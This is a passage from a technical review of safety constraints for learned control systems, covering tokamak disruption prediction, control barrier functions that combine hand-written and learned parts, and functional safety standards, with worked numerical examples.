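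It first selected edge collisionality, which compares how often electrons near the plasma's edge collide with how fast they travel around the machine. It then selected β, the plasma's pressure divided by the magnetic field's pressure, and then the safety factor q, which describes how tightly the magnetic field lines wind around the ring. The table gives each constraint's AUC, which measures how well the constraint ranks discharges approaching the density limit above stable ones.

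| Constraint | AUC |
|---|---|
| Greenwald fraction | 0.918 |
| Greenwald fraction, using only the density at the edge | 0.853 |
| Greenwald fraction, adjusted for heating power | 0.922 |
| Collisionality | about the same as the Greenwald fraction |
| Collisionality and β, fitted powers | 0.956 |
| Collisionality, β and q, fitted powers | 0.962 |
| Collisionality × β × q | 0.965 |

Adding more variables brought no further improvement. The simple product in the last row is as accurate as the best fitted formula, within the uncertainty of 0.007 on each score. ITER requires a 95% detection rate for predicting the loss of heat. When the alarm threshold is set to detect 95% of density limits, the product raises false alarms in 16.6% of stable discharges, compared with 27.0% for the Greenwald fraction. At 90% detection, the false alarm rates are 8.6% and 22.2%.

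Because the constraint is a readable power law, physicists can compare it with theory. Earlier work on turbulence had predicted that heat losses would rise sharply once this product exceeded a threshold, and the density limits in the data lie in roughly the predicted range. The final formula is therefore only partly learned. The search identified the three variables, physicists used theory to set all three powers to 1, and the data were needed only to set the alarm threshold.

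A readable formula also shows how a constraint will behave on a new machine. Solved for the density, the product gives

n_limit ∝ n_G × √T

where T is the temperature at the edge, and a further factor for the plasma's size and shape is left out. This explains why Greenwald's formula works fairly well, and also what it is missing. If the edge becomes four times hotter and nothing else changes, the permitted density doubles.

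The two constraints give different predictions for ITER. Its planned Greenwald fraction of 0.85 is well within the range where present machines reach the density limit. But ITER's edge should be very hot, so its value of the product is far below that range. If the new formula is right, the Greenwald limit makes false unsafe errors that reduce fusion power, since a 20% higher density would give 44% more power. If the formula is wrong, relying on it would be a false safe error on a machine that cannot tolerate one. Maris and colleagues advise caution about extrapolating this far.

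The study covers only one cause of disruptions and leaves out the start and end of each discharge. It also relies on data from 325 density limits in machines that could survive them.

### From a formula to a controller

Maris and colleagues have already used an earlier version of the formula to control a real plasma. In *Prediction and real-time control of the tokamak L-mode density limit*, they used collisionality multiplied by β to the power 0.4, which they had learned from more than 150 density limits in L-mode, the state in which a plasma holds its heat less well. At 95% detection, it gave false alarms in 2.3% of stable discharges, about a sixth of the Greenwald fraction's rate. Neural networks and random forests had similar false alarm rates, so choosing a readable formula did not reduce accuracy. The later study's higher rates probably come partly from including H-mode, the state with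 better confinement, where the later formula makes more of its errors.

On the DIII-D tokamak in the United States, the control system calculated this value continuously. When it passed a set threshold, one controller lowered the target density and another increased the heating in steps. The Greenwald limit would not suggest the second response, because it does not depend on temperature. In the learned formula, heating helps because electrons collide less often in a hotter plasma. The controllers prevented density-limit disruptions in 16 of 17 discharges. (One failure in 17 is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 29%.)

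Such controllers can be moved to other machines. *H-Mode density limit disruption avoidance in ASDEX Upgrade, TCV and JET* reports that researchers successfully transferred avoidance schemes between these three European tokamaks. But a controller needs a reliable estimate of the density while the plasma is running. In *Applications of a novel model-based real-time observer for electron density profile control*, Pastore, Sauter and colleagues (2026) combined two kinds of measurement on TCV with a physical model, so that a faulty sensor would not mislead the controller. They used the resulting density estimate to hold high-performance plasmas at a Greenwald fraction of about 0.80 while avoiding disruptions.

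### Borrowing failures from another machine

Most causes of disruptions have no formula as good as this one. A neural network can learn warning signs from sensor data, but a new machine has no disruptions to train it on. In *Disruption prediction for future tokamak reactors from different perspectives*, Zheng, Ai and colleagues (2025) tested whether disruptions on an older machine can make up for the missing data, with J-TEXT as the older machine and EAST standing in for the new one. They trained the network on either 2 or 20 EAST discharges, half of them disruptive, with or without 1,021 discharges from J-TEXT.

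They also tried adding physics in two ways. One penalises the network when it contradicts known limits, such as those on density and the safety factor. The other trains the network to reconstruct known warning signs of a disruption from the sensor data, so that it learns to represent them.

| Training discharges | No physics | Known limits | Known warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 from EAST | 0.799 | 0.836 | 0.804 |
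| 2 from EAST, 1,021 from J-TEXT | 0.809 | 0.803 | 0.776 |
| 20 from EAST | 0.876 | 0.890 | 0.905 |
| 20 from EAST, 1,021 from J-TEXT | 0.921 | 0.945 | 0.948 |

With two discharges from the new machine, EAST, the best option was to add the known limits and leave out the data from the old machine, J-TEXT. Adding the J-TEXT data to the known limits lowered the score from 0.836 to 0.803. With twenty EAST discharges, the J-TEXT data improved every score. With the known limits included, going from two to twenty EAST discharges raised the score by 0.054, and then adding the 1,021 J-TEXT discharges raised it by another 0.055.

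Zheng and colleagues write that the known limits help protect the network from being misled by the other machine's data. Their results do not support this for two EAST discharges, where the network scored 0.803 with the limits and 0.809 without. The difference is too small to show that the limits did harm, especially since the paper doesn't report how much the scores vary with the choice of discharges.

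It is also unclear what the scores measure, because the table does not name its metric. The group's poster, *J-TEXT's Efforts on Disruption Prediction of Future Rectors*, describes the best result as a detection rate above 94%, but the format of the scores suggests AUCs. An earlier study with the same number of J-TEXT discharges, *Cross-tokamak disruption prediction via domain adaptation and generalization* by Xue, Zheng and colleagues, gave AUCs as four-digit decimals, like the scores here, and detection rates as percentages. If the scores are detection rates, they are hard to compare without the false alarm rates.

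Borrowed data can hurt because they outnumber the machine's own. For example, two EAST discharges make up only 0.2% of a training set of 1,023. *Transferable Cross-Tokamak Disruption Prediction with Deep Hybrid Neural Network Feature Extractor* (2022) found the same problem when mixing data from the two machines weakened the network's ability to learn what is specific to EAST.

One remedy is to train the network so that a second network cannot identify the source machine from the first network's internal summary of the data. Xue and colleagues tested this on 506 EAST discharges, using disruptions from J-TEXT and a third tokamak, HL-2A. With 20 EAST discharges in the training set, the method achieved an AUC of 0.872, compared with 0.794 for simple mixing. With no EAST discharges in training, it detected 90% of disruptions but raised false alarms in 31% of normal discharges.

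In *Predicting disruption in future tokamaks with fewer data by more physics-guided*, Shen reports a similar pattern for predictors that use features chosen by physicists.

| Data from the machine itself | Tested on | Disruptions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of discharges | J-TEXT | 97% | 5% |
| 20 disruptive, 120 normal | J-TEXT | 90% | 10% |
| 10 disruptive, 100 normal, plus borrowed data | EAST | 90% | 26% |
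| None, only borrowed data | EAST | 90% | 30% |

The tests used two different machines, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, physics and data from other machines seem able to keep the detection rate at 90% without local data, but with false alarms in almost a third of normal discharges.

### Detectors trained on normal operation

A new machine will produce normal discharges long before it has produced many disruptions. An anomaly detector learns what normal operation looks like and raises an alarm when something differs. One example is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses sensor data into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. If it has trained only on normal data, it reconstructs unfamiliar data less accurately, so a large reconstruction error is a warning sign. Zheng and colleagues report that four kinds of detector trained only on normal discharges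 caught about 90% of disruptions on J-TEXT and EAST, with false alarms below 10%.

These detectors still need normal data from the machine they protect, and there is none before the first discharge. The researchers trained an autoencoder on J-TEXT, used it on EAST from the first discharge, and retrained it regularly on new EAST data. Older discharges gradually counted for less, and the alarm threshold adjusted to the current style of operation. This detector caught 85.9% of disruptions at least 20 ms in advance, with false alarms in 6.2% of normal discharges.

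That result did not come from normal data alone, because the detector can also learn from disruptions when it has them. Its training minimises

loss = average of [ E for normal samples, αβ/E for samples before a disruption ]

where E is the reconstruction error and α is a weight that people choose in advance. The term αβ/E rewards the network for reconstructing the signs of a disruption badly. The factor β is the number of normal samples divided by the number of samples from before a disruption, or zero if there are none of the latter. With 900 normal samples and 10 from before a disruption, β is 90, so the 10 count about as much as the 900 when α is 1.

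This performance would not be enough for ITER, because the detector misses one disruption in seven and ITER allows at most one in twenty. False alarms are also a bigger problem when disruptions are rare. If 10 of 1,000 discharges were about to disrupt, the detector would catch about 9 of them and raise about 61 false alarms, so seven out of eight alarms would be false.

An anomaly is also not the same as a danger. When operators try a new kind of plasma, it looks abnormal even if it is harmless, so the detector has to keep adapting. But a detector that adapts to recent discharges might classify a slow drift towards a dangerous state as normal.

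### A budget for disruptions

In a synopsis of the same work, Zheng and colleagues point out that a single unmitigated disruption at high performance could be catastrophic for a future reactor, but that operators could plan for a limited number of milder ones. These would provide training data for a detector before the machine moves to riskier operation.

To plan this, the researchers assign each discharge a cost. The planned cost is

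(I_p − lowest I_p)/(spread of I_p) + (B − lowest B)/(spread of B)

where B is the strength of the magnetic field and the spread is the standard deviation. A discharge whose current is two standard deviations above the minimum and whose field is one above it costs 3. If the discharge disrupts, two similar terms account for the plasma's thermal energy and how fast the current collapses.

The researchers sorted past discharges into five classes by plasma current and treated disruptions in the two lowest classes as harmless. In each test, they removed some of the most damaging discharges from the training set. In one test, they trained a detector mainly on classes 1 to 4, with only ten discharges from class 5, and used it to predict disruptions in the rest of class 5.

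| Removed from training | Cost of the training data | AUC | Cost of missed disruptions, share of test budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 from class 4 | 1,415 | 0.94 | 2.3% |
| 35 from class 4 | 1,196 | 0.97 | 3.5% |
| 15 from class 3 | 1,583 | 0.95 | 2.5% |
| 25 from class 3 | 1,502 | 0.91 | 4.3% |
| 30 from class 3 | 1,469 | 0.92 | 5.1% |

The second row has the highest AUC, but its missed disruptions cost 50% more than those in the first row. A detector that ranks discharges better can therefore be worse at protecting the machine. The first and last rows have similar training costs but very different results, so the choice of training discharges within a budget matters.

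Zheng and colleagues conclude that more training data do not always help, but the table can't show this because it has no row in which nothing was removed. The cost also ignores false alarms, so a detector that raised an alarm in every discharge would get a perfect score. Operators would have to set a separate limit on false alarms. The idea also depends on mild disruptions resembling severe ones closely enough that a detector trained on the mild ones can recognize the severe ones.

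### Simulated disruptions

Simulating disruptions causes no damage, but a detector trained on simulations has to work with real sensors. Liu and colleagues trained a network on 2,093 EAST discharges and tested it on J-TEXT. It was right about 91% of the time on EAST. A network trained only on labelled EAST discharges was right 26% of the time on J-TEXT and raised false alarms in 91% of normal discharges there. Pre-training on 18 million unlabelled segments of EAST data raised accuracy on J-TEXT to 50%.

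The researchers then simulated J-TEXT plasmas, some of which disrupted after impurities entered them. A second program calculated what J-TEXT's sensors would have recorded. Because the simulations took a lot of computation, the researchers took readings at 12 positions around the ring and used those from each position as a separate training example.

The simulated signals were too clean to be realistic, so the team split each one into waves of different frequencies, kept the timing of the waves, and replaced their strengths with averages from real EAST discharges. They tested the results on 296 disruptive and 1,300 normal J-TEXT discharges. The balanced accuracy in the last column is calculated from their figures.

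| Training data | Disruptions detected | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAST only | 79% | 56% | 50% | 61.5% |
| With untreated simulations | 92% | 73% | 39% | 59.5% |
| With adapted simulations | 69% | 45% | 57% | 62% |

A detector that never raised an alarm would be 81% accurate on these discharges, well above the 57% that Liu and colleagues present as an improvement from 50%. Balanced accuracy hardly changed. The final network raised about 140 fewer false alarms than the network that had no simulated data, but it missed about 30 more disruptions. On a machine where a missed disruption is much worse than a false alarm, the final network could easily be the worse of the two.

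The method may also need data that a new machine does not have before its first discharge. As the paper describes it, one step matches the simulated signals to real measurements from the target machine. The simulations also cover only some of the ways a plasma can disrupt. Simulation has not yet replaced data from real disruptions, though the results might improve if Liu and colleagues simulate more kinds of instability and more starting conditions, as they plan to.

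### Learning the dynamics and keeping the written limits

A model of how the plasma moves can learn from any discharge, so it doesn't need examples of failure as a detector does. *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model to plan the ramp-down, the phase in which operators reduce the current and end the discharge. Ramp-downs are risky because they push the plasma towards several limits at once. For example, if the current falls faster than the density, the Greenwald fraction rises. In a record-breaking campaign at JET, a large European tokamak, most disruptions happened during ramp-down. Raising the current there from 3 to 3.5 million amperes increased the disruption rate from about 20% to about 50%.

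The model combines equations for the plasma's energy and number of particles with neural networks for the parts that physics describes poorly. For instance, one network can correct the formula for how long the plasma holds its energy, by at most 25% in either direction. This structure reduces the data needed. Only five of the 311 ramp-downs in the training set came from the high-performance plasmas that the researchers wanted to control, and those five were incomplete.

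The researchers still wrote the constraints by hand, setting limits on the Greenwald fraction, the safety factor, the plasma's pressure and how fast the plasma would drift up or down if control failed. A reinforcement learning program then used the model, which can simulate about 10,000 ramp-downs per second, to search for one that stayed within the limits despite uncertainty about the plasma. The team programmed the result into TCV's control system before each discharge, so no learned controller made decisions while the plasma was running.

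The target was to bring the current below 40,000 amperes and the stored energy below 0.5 kJ without a disruption.

| TCV discharges | Result |
|---|---|
| Two with the original ramp-down | disrupted at about 80,000 amperes and 4 kJ |
| First with a planned ramp-down | reached the target, then disrupted; an old software fault had distorted the plasma's shape |
| Two more | used to fix the software fault |
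| Next | disrupted after the plasma drifted vertically |
| Last four, after retraining | all ended below the target current |

The vertical drift showed that the plan did not account for small errors in the distance between the plasma and the inner wall. One such error had made the plasma about ten times more unstable. The researchers added similar errors to the simulated ramp-downs and used the program to find a plan that tolerated them. A later discharge had similar errors but remained stable.

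Two of the last four discharges also tested extrapolation. The researchers raised the current from 140,000 to 170,000 amperes, a level for which they had no high-performance ramp-down data. They circulated their predictions among themselves before running the experiment. Both discharges ended successfully, although in one a heating beam failed and an instability appeared that the model did not include.

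The stored energy at the end was significantly lower than in five earlier high-performance discharges (p = 0.0025, or 0.0020 with the two software-fixing discharges included). The improvement in current was significant only without those two (p = 0.024, against 0.12 with them). Wang and colleagues urge caution because there were few discharges and a tokamak's condition changes over time. By the zero-failure rule, four successes in a row exclude only failure rates above 53%.

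The experiment also depended on disruptions that TCV could survive. One of them revealed the sensitivity to the wall distance, but a similar disruption on a reactor at full power could have caused serious damage. ITER and similar machines will start at low performance and increase it gradually, so their operators could retrain the model at each step while disruptions are still mild. This would work only if each step were small enough for the model to extrapolate correctly. In 5% of the ramp-downs used to check the model, its predictions could be far off, and it does not yet include the build-up of impurities or some of the instabilities that have caused disruptions at JET.

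## Can the written and the learned parts be combined?

For the ramp-downs at TCV, people wrote the limits and a program learned how the plasma moves. Safety constraints can combine hand-written and learned parts in several other ways, each of which gives a different guarantee.

| Design | Written | Learned | Data | The guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge a cautious barrier | a valid but overly strict barrier function | a correction to it | simulated runs | new certification of the enlarged barrier |
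| Learn the dynamics | the failure set and the barrier | the model or its error | ordinary operation | the true error staying within a margin |
| Learn the parameters | the form of the barrier | a few numbers | sampled states or past runs | which numbers the program may change |
| Learn the limit on actions | the failure set, sometimes also a safe region | the permitted actions in each state | many trials, some of them unsafe | a bound on the learning error |
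| Add an outer limit | a hard limit | a second limit inside it | any of the above | the outer limit alone |

### Enlarging a cautious barrier

A barrier function for the whole safe region is hard to write, but one for part of it is often easy. If an obstacle is square, a designer can draw a circle around it and write a barrier function for the circle. Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2022), in *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function*, start from a handcrafted barrier ĥ of this kind and train a neural network to supply the missing part, Δh:

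h(x) = ĥ(x) + Δh(x)

In one of their tests, the square had sides of 2 and the circle a radius of 3, so the circle covered seven times the area of the obstacle. The method recovers some of this lost space in four steps:

1. Run the simulated system with a filter that uses the current h.
2. At regular intervals, use the model to predict where this filter will lead. If the prediction contains an unsafe state, store it as an example of danger and hand control to a slower planner that searches several steps ahead for safe actions.
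3. Adjust Δh so that h is positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones, and so that the barrier condition holds for the recorded actions.
4. Repeat with the new h.

The unsafe states occur only in the model's predictions, so the system never has to enter them. But the method needs an accurate model.

In the simplest task, the handcrafted barrier limited a moving object to 2 m/s when the true limit was 3 m/s. The learned barrier raised the permitted speed to almost 3 m/s. It was inaccurate only near the start and end of the route, where the object had never travelled that fast. For a ball balanced on a beam, the handcrafted barrier kept the beam's angle below 0.5 radians. In the runs with the learned barrier, the angle stayed within the true limit of 0.75 radians. The paper doesn't report what share of the safe region the method recovered in the harder tasks.

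In *Data-Efficient Control Barrier Function Refinement* (2023), Dai, Huang and colleagues reduce the amount of data needed by training more often on the examples that the network gets most wrong. If three stored states have errors of 0, 1 and 3, the program picks them with probabilities of 0, 1/4 and 3/4. The researchers tested this on a wheeled robot, with 200 runs of 1,000 steps, and on a two-jointed arm, with 80 runs of 3,000 steps. Training converged sooner than with uniform sampling, but the robot and the arm ended up equally close to their obstacles either way, so the final safe region was no larger.

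The proof for ĥ does not cover the sum of ĥ and a neural network, so the enlarged barrier must be certified separately. Tonkens and Herbert (2022), in *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, instead compute the enlargement by improving an expert's barrier with dynamic programming, and each round is provably at least as safe as the one before. Dynamic programming becomes impractical with many state variables, which is where a learned correction should be most useful. But the systems in both refinement papers had four state variables or fewer, few enough to compute the barrier directly.

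### Keeping the barrier and learning the dynamics

Sometimes engineers trust their barrier function but not their model. They can then add a learned correction to the barrier condition, together with a margin for its uncertainty:

(dh/dt according to the model) + e − kσ ≥ −αh

Here e is the learned estimate of the model's error, σ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and k is the number of σ to allow for.

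For the braking car, it is simplest to apply the correction to the deceleration. Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h on a wet road, 100 m from the obstacle, and the barrier uses the wet-road value of 4.8 m/s². With α at 1 per second, the car must slow down at 1.4 m/s² or more. Records of ordinary driving show that it slows by 0.3 m/s² less than the filter commands. With k = 2, the required command depends on σ:

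| Uncertainty σ | Required command |
|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s² | 1.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.9 m/s² |
| 1 m/s² | 1.4 + 0.3 + 2 = 3.7 m/s² |
| 2 m/s² | 1.4 + 0.3 + 4 = 5.7 m/s² |

The last value is more than the wet road allows, so no permitted action is left. A large uncertainty can therefore disable the filter rather than only make it more cautious.

This design can use data from ordinary operation because every recorded stop contains information about the dynamics. But gentle stops provide little information about braking at the limit of grip, where the filter needs the model most. The guarantee holds only if the true error stays within kσ, so σ has to grow where data are sparse. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) describes Gaussian processes as a popular way to estimate such uncertainties. A Gaussian process is a statistical model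 that predicts a value and its uncertainty, which is usually larger further from the data.

Their tutorial also covers ways to build physics into the learned model. For example, a program can represent friction as a matrix L multiplied by its own transpose, so that friction can only remove energy from the system, whatever numbers the program learns for L. Or a network can predict a driver's steering and acceleration, and equations of motion turn these into a path, so no predicted path exceeds what the car can physically do. These constraints rule out impossible models, such as one in which friction speeds a car up, but not a plausible model that overestimates the car's grip.

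### Learning the numbers in a written formula

Some numbers in a barrier condition are safe to learn from almost any data. One is the rate at which the barrier may fall. For a system that moves in discrete steps, the condition is

h(next state) ≥ (1 − λ) h(current state), with λ between 0 and 1

If h is non-negative now, it will also be non-negative at the next step, whatever the value of λ, so a program can choose a new λ at every step. A bad choice makes the system slow or jerky but does not break the guarantee, as long as some action satisfies the condition. *Model Free Barrier Functions via Implicit Evading Maneuvers* (Squires, Konda and colleagues, 2021) proves that such an action always exists if h is the smallest margin during a fixed evasive manoeuvre, because h cannot fall while the system carries out that manoeuvre.

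The corresponding number for the braking car is α. At 100 km/h on a dry road, the car has to start slowing down 112 m from the obstacle if α is 0.5 per second, 84 m if it is 1 and 70 m if it is 2. All three values are safe, so α could be chosen to suit passengers' preferences. Dai and colleagues also changed this number after training their barrier for the ball and beam. Every run stayed safe, and higher values brought the beam closer to its limit.

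The deceleration a is different because it determines where the boundary lies, so an overestimate breaks the guarantee.

Lee, Kim and Ames (2023), in *A Data-driven Method for Safety-critical Control*, also learn numbers that move the boundary. They start from a written constraint z(x) ≥ 0 and stretch and shift it:

h(x) = z(Dx + c) + ε

Here D contains the stretching factors, and c and ε are offsets. Without running any trials, the method samples random states that satisfy the written constraint. It uses a known model to find those in which some available action can stop z from changing, and keeps sampling until the share of such states settles. It then chooses the numbers that give the largest region inside the boundary of these states.

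The fitted barrier needs a separate check. The argument for its safety assumes that the system can stay in a larger region containing the fitted one, but a system can leave the fitted region while remaining in the larger one.

A fixed form can also have errors that no choice of parameters corrects. If z is the distance d to the obstacle, stretching and shifting it cannot produce the term v²/(2a), so the barrier will not depend on speed, however many states the program samples.

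### Learning the limit on actions directly

A filter needs only the set of actions permitted in the current state. If nobody has a model of the system, a program can try to learn that set directly.

Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes*, train a network to draw a straight boundary between permitted and forbidden actions in each state x:

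a(x)ᵀu ≥ b(x)

The network outputs a and b, where a is not the deceleration a used above. If the action u consists of steering and braking, the boundary is a line on a graph of steering against braking.

One version of the method starts from a region that engineers have already verified as safe. The program samples states in this region, tries random actions in each and records whether the system is still inside the region after a short time. Training on these records penalises the filter more for mistaking an unsafe action for a safe one than for the opposite error. On three tasks with a pole balanced on a simulated cart, the filter prevented every violation without retraining between tasks.

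The other version needs no verified region and learns by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for each failure. It worked on a simulated running robot with 16 state variables, for which a verified region would be hard to find. But the robot violated the constraint about as often as with an existing method that learns the task and the constraint together. The task controller also led the robot into states unlike those the filter had trained on.

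A straight boundary sometimes can't separate the safe actions from the unsafe ones. A car approaching an obstacle may be able to avoid it by swerving hard left or hard right, but not by continuing straight ahead. No single line permits both swerves and forbids the actions between them, so the filter has to block one of the safe swerves.

He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, avoid this restriction by learning a score Q for each combination of state and action. Apart from a change of sign, one version uses the same recursion as V:

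Q(s, u) = min{ ℓ(s), max over u′ of Q(s′, u′) }

Here s′ is the recorded state that followed action u, and u′ is the next action. The filter permits any action with a non-negative score and doesn't need a model to predict s′ while the system is running.

They compared this filter with one that used a learned model and a learned barrier. In the test, a simulated car had to reach a goal among four round obstacles from each of 141 starting states.

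| Car's controller | Safe runs, no filter | Safe runs, learned model and barrier | Safe runs, state-action score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the goal, ignores obstacles | 58% | 79% | 100% |
| Heads for the goal, steers away from obstacles | 82% | 81% | 100% |
| Trained without a penalty for violations | 71% | 79% | 96% |
| Trained with a penalty for violations | 82% | 89% | 100% |

He and colleagues suggest that the rival filter did worse because errors in its model and its barrier added up. This is plausible, but the comparison may be unfair, because they trained the state-action score on a constraint tightened by 0.2 and mention no such margin for the rival. The result is therefore not evidence against learned dynamics with a proper uncertainty margin.

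Another version, which learns from an expert controller, has a safety guarantee. If the learning error is at most ε, tightening the written constraint by 2ε/(1 − β) is enough to keep the system safe, where β is a setting between 0 and 1. With their values of 0.083 for ε and 0.1 for β, the required tightening is 0.18, just within the 0.2 they used. But they measured ε on the training samples, which is weak evidence about the error elsewhere. The results in the table come from the reinforcement learning version, which has no guarantee.

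Learning without a model also takes a lot of data. The car has four state variables and two actions, so the score has six inputs instead of four, and the number of samples needed to cover them grows exponentially with the number of inputs. He and colleagues used a million random samples and acknowledge that collecting them inevitably involves violations, so a simulator is almost essential.

Squires and colleagues learn a barrier from the outcomes of whole runs. They simulated two aircraft from random starting states under an existing filter, recorded the smallest separation in each run, and trained a network to predict it from the starting state. They then used the prediction as the new barrier and repeated the process five times. By the fifth round, the aircraft came within 25 m of each other in 0.5% of the runs that the barrier had classified as safe at the start, compared with 9% without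 a barrier. Unlike the original barrier, the learned one has no proof, because the network's predictions contain errors.

### A written limit outside a learned one

Engineers can combine a learned limit with a hard written one, so that the system may take an action only if both permit it. The radiotherapy planner used fixed dose limits and a learned limit on risk in this way. The written limit keeps whatever guarantee it had, however badly the learned one performs, which can matter a great deal in a safety case.

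The combined system permits an action only if both the written and the learned limits permit it, so a dangerous action gets through only if both limits wrongly permit it. Suppose the written limit permits 5% of dangerous actions and the learned limit permits 2%. If their errors are independent, the two rates can be multiplied, and 0.1% of dangerous actions get through. Without that assumption, the rate can be anywhere from 0 to 2%.

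Suppose both limits rely on the same distance sensor. In 1% of dangerous situations, the sensor reports too great a distance and both limits fail. In the other 99%, the errors are independent. To match the overall rates, the written limit must fail in 4/99 of these situations and the learned one in 1/99. The combined rate is

0.01 + 0.99 × (4/99) × (1/99) = 1.04%

This is ten times the rate that multiplication gives, and nearly all of it comes from the shared sensor. A shared model has the same effect. If both limits assume dry-road braking, both will permit late braking in the rain.

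Separate sensors and models help, but they don't guarantee independence, because some situations are difficult for both limits. Suppose 10% of dangerous situations occur in rain. The written limit fails in 41% of these and in 1% of the others, which is 5% overall. The learned limit fails in 11% and 1%, or 2% overall. Even if the errors are independent within each kind of weather, the combined rate is

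0.1 × 0.41 × 0.11 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.46%

| How the errors are related | Dangerous actions that get through |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.10% |
| Both more common in rain | 0.46% |
| A shared sensor fails in 1% of cases | 1.04% |
| The written limit misses everything the learned one misses | 2.00% |

In the last case, the written limit adds no protection against the learned limit's errors. This could happen if engineers used the written limit to label the training data.

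Multiplying the two limits' failure rates also understates how much testing is needed. By the zero-failure rule, about 60 tests without a failure support a rate below 5% for one limit, and about 150 support a rate below 2% for the other. The product of those rates is 1 in 1,000, but the 210 tests do not support a combined rate that low. Supporting it takes about 3,000 dangerous test situations, with at least one limit refusing the action in each.

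Adding a second limit causes more false unsafe errors, because either limit can block a harmless action. If one blocks 10% of harmless actions and the other 15%, together they block between 15% and 25%. Two limits can also conflict and leave no permitted action, as with the aircraft flying between two others. Squires and colleagues prove that the larger of two valid barrier functions is also a valid barrier function, so a designer can safely merge two proven regions into a bigger one. No such rule holds for the smaller of the two, which corresponds to enforcing both limits. The designer therefore has to check that some action always satisfies both limits, or decide in advance which limit takes priority.

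### When prior knowledge costs more than it saves

People often combine written and learned parts to save data. This works if the written part is roughly right, as with the templates that reduced the need for labels, but it doesn't work in general.

Suppose engineers want to know a car's deceleration on a wet road to within 0.1 m/s², with 95% confidence. The true value is 4.8, and individual stops vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.5. They can average the measured stops alone or include a prior estimate that counts as much as ten stops.

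| Prior estimate | Stops needed |
|---|---|
| None | 97 |
| 4.8 m/s², the correct value | 75 |
| 6.9 m/s², the dry-road value | 355 |

The correct prior saves 22 stops, and the wrong one adds 258. Until the measurements outweigh it, the wrong prior also makes the brakes seem better than they are, which is the dangerous kind of error. Engineers who suspect that a prior is wrong can give it less weight, but then it saves fewer stops if it is right. Similarly, training the physics-guided disruption predictors on known warning signs lowered their score when almost all the data came from another machine.

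A poorly shaped starting barrier creates its own problems. Squires and colleagues examined two handcrafted barriers for aircraft. One assumes that both aircraft keep flying straight, so it treats two aircraft pointing at each other as unsafe even if they are hundreds of kilometres apart. The other assumes that both aircraft turn in the same direction. It can force a large detour when two aircraft are about to pass on each other's left, less than four turning radii apart (about 290 m at the simulated speed of 15 m/s and turning rate of 12 degrees per second). Aircraft that would have passed far apart can then end up barely outside the minimum separation.

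More data does not automatically remove such flaws. The first barrier that Squires and colleagues fitted, using runs in which the aircraft simply flew towards their goals, had the same problem with head-on encounters. They needed further rounds of simulation with the filter switched on to enlarge the safe region.

A starting barrier that is too permissive is more dangerous. Dai and colleagues assume that the handcrafted barrier never marks an unsafe state as safe. In the speed-limit task, they gave unsafe examples no weight in training and relied on the handcrafted barrier to keep those states forbidden. If that barrier had permitted too high a speed, the training was not designed to correct it. Their experiments also don't show how much starting from a handcrafted barrier reduced the data needed, because they compare the result only with the handcrafted barrier, not with one learned from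 scratch.

*Learning to Nudge* (2026), on robots that work among densely packed objects, reports that a barrier trained with a poor initial controller often marked too many states as unsafe, and that poor early training could also make it mark unsafe states as safe. To correct these errors, the method simulates the safest available actions from recorded states near the boundary, relabels the states according to what happens, and retrains the barrier. This process can repeat until the barrier classifies every state in the dataset correctly. Each round needs new simulated runs, so a poor start reduces the amount of data saved by combining the written and learned parts.

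## What do safety standards and regulators require of each?

Data are only part of what a constraint costs. A company that sells a machine also has to show that it is safe, and the evidence it needs depends partly on whether people wrote the machine's safety functions or a program learned them. (A safety function is a protective job, such as stopping a forklift before it hits someone.)

### How engineers show that a system is safe enough

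Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on its controls working correctly. Industrial standards describe how to achieve and demonstrate it. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) surveys what those standards have in common.

Engineers start with a hazard analysis, listing what could cause harm and estimating how likely and severe that harm would be. They write a safety specification, which records what the system should do, its hazards and the measures against each one. They also define the conditions in which the system has to be safe, such as dry floors and speeds up to 10 km/h. Finally, they verify that the system meets the specification and validate that it is safe in use. If the risk is still too high, they revise the design and repeat the process.

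Older standards deal mainly with faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, also covers harm from a system in which nothing is broken. For example, an automatic brake may work exactly as specified but use the dry-road deceleration in the rain.

How much risk is acceptable depends on industry standards and regulators. Hess and colleagues write the acceptance criterion A_H, the highest tolerable rate of severe harm, as a product of four factors:

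A_H = R_HB × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C)

R_HB is the rate of hazardous behaviour, P(E|HB) is the probability that this behaviour leads to a critical event, P(C|E) is the probability that the event cannot be controlled, and P(S|C) is the probability that severe harm follows.

Suppose a driverless forklift may cause at most one severe injury in 10 million operating hours. When its learned controller makes an error and drives where it should not, someone is in the way 1% of the time, and 10% of collisions cause a severe injury. Without a safety filter, every such encounter ends in a collision, so the controller may make at most one error per 10,000 hours. A filter that stops the forklift in most of these encounters lets the controller make errors more often. The last two columns apply the zero-failure rule at 95% confidence.

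| Critical events the filter fails to control | Permitted controller errors | Error-free hours needed to show this | Successful filter trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no filter) | 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | none |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 30 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 hours | 300 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 hours | 30 | 3,000 |

With a filter that is ten times better, the controller can make ten times as many errors at the same risk, but showing that the filter is better takes ten times as many trials. This is usually worthwhile, because engineers can test a filter with a dummy in the forklift's path. However, the trials have to resemble the events that this controller causes. A new controller that approaches people faster would raise P(C|E) even if the filter stayed the same.

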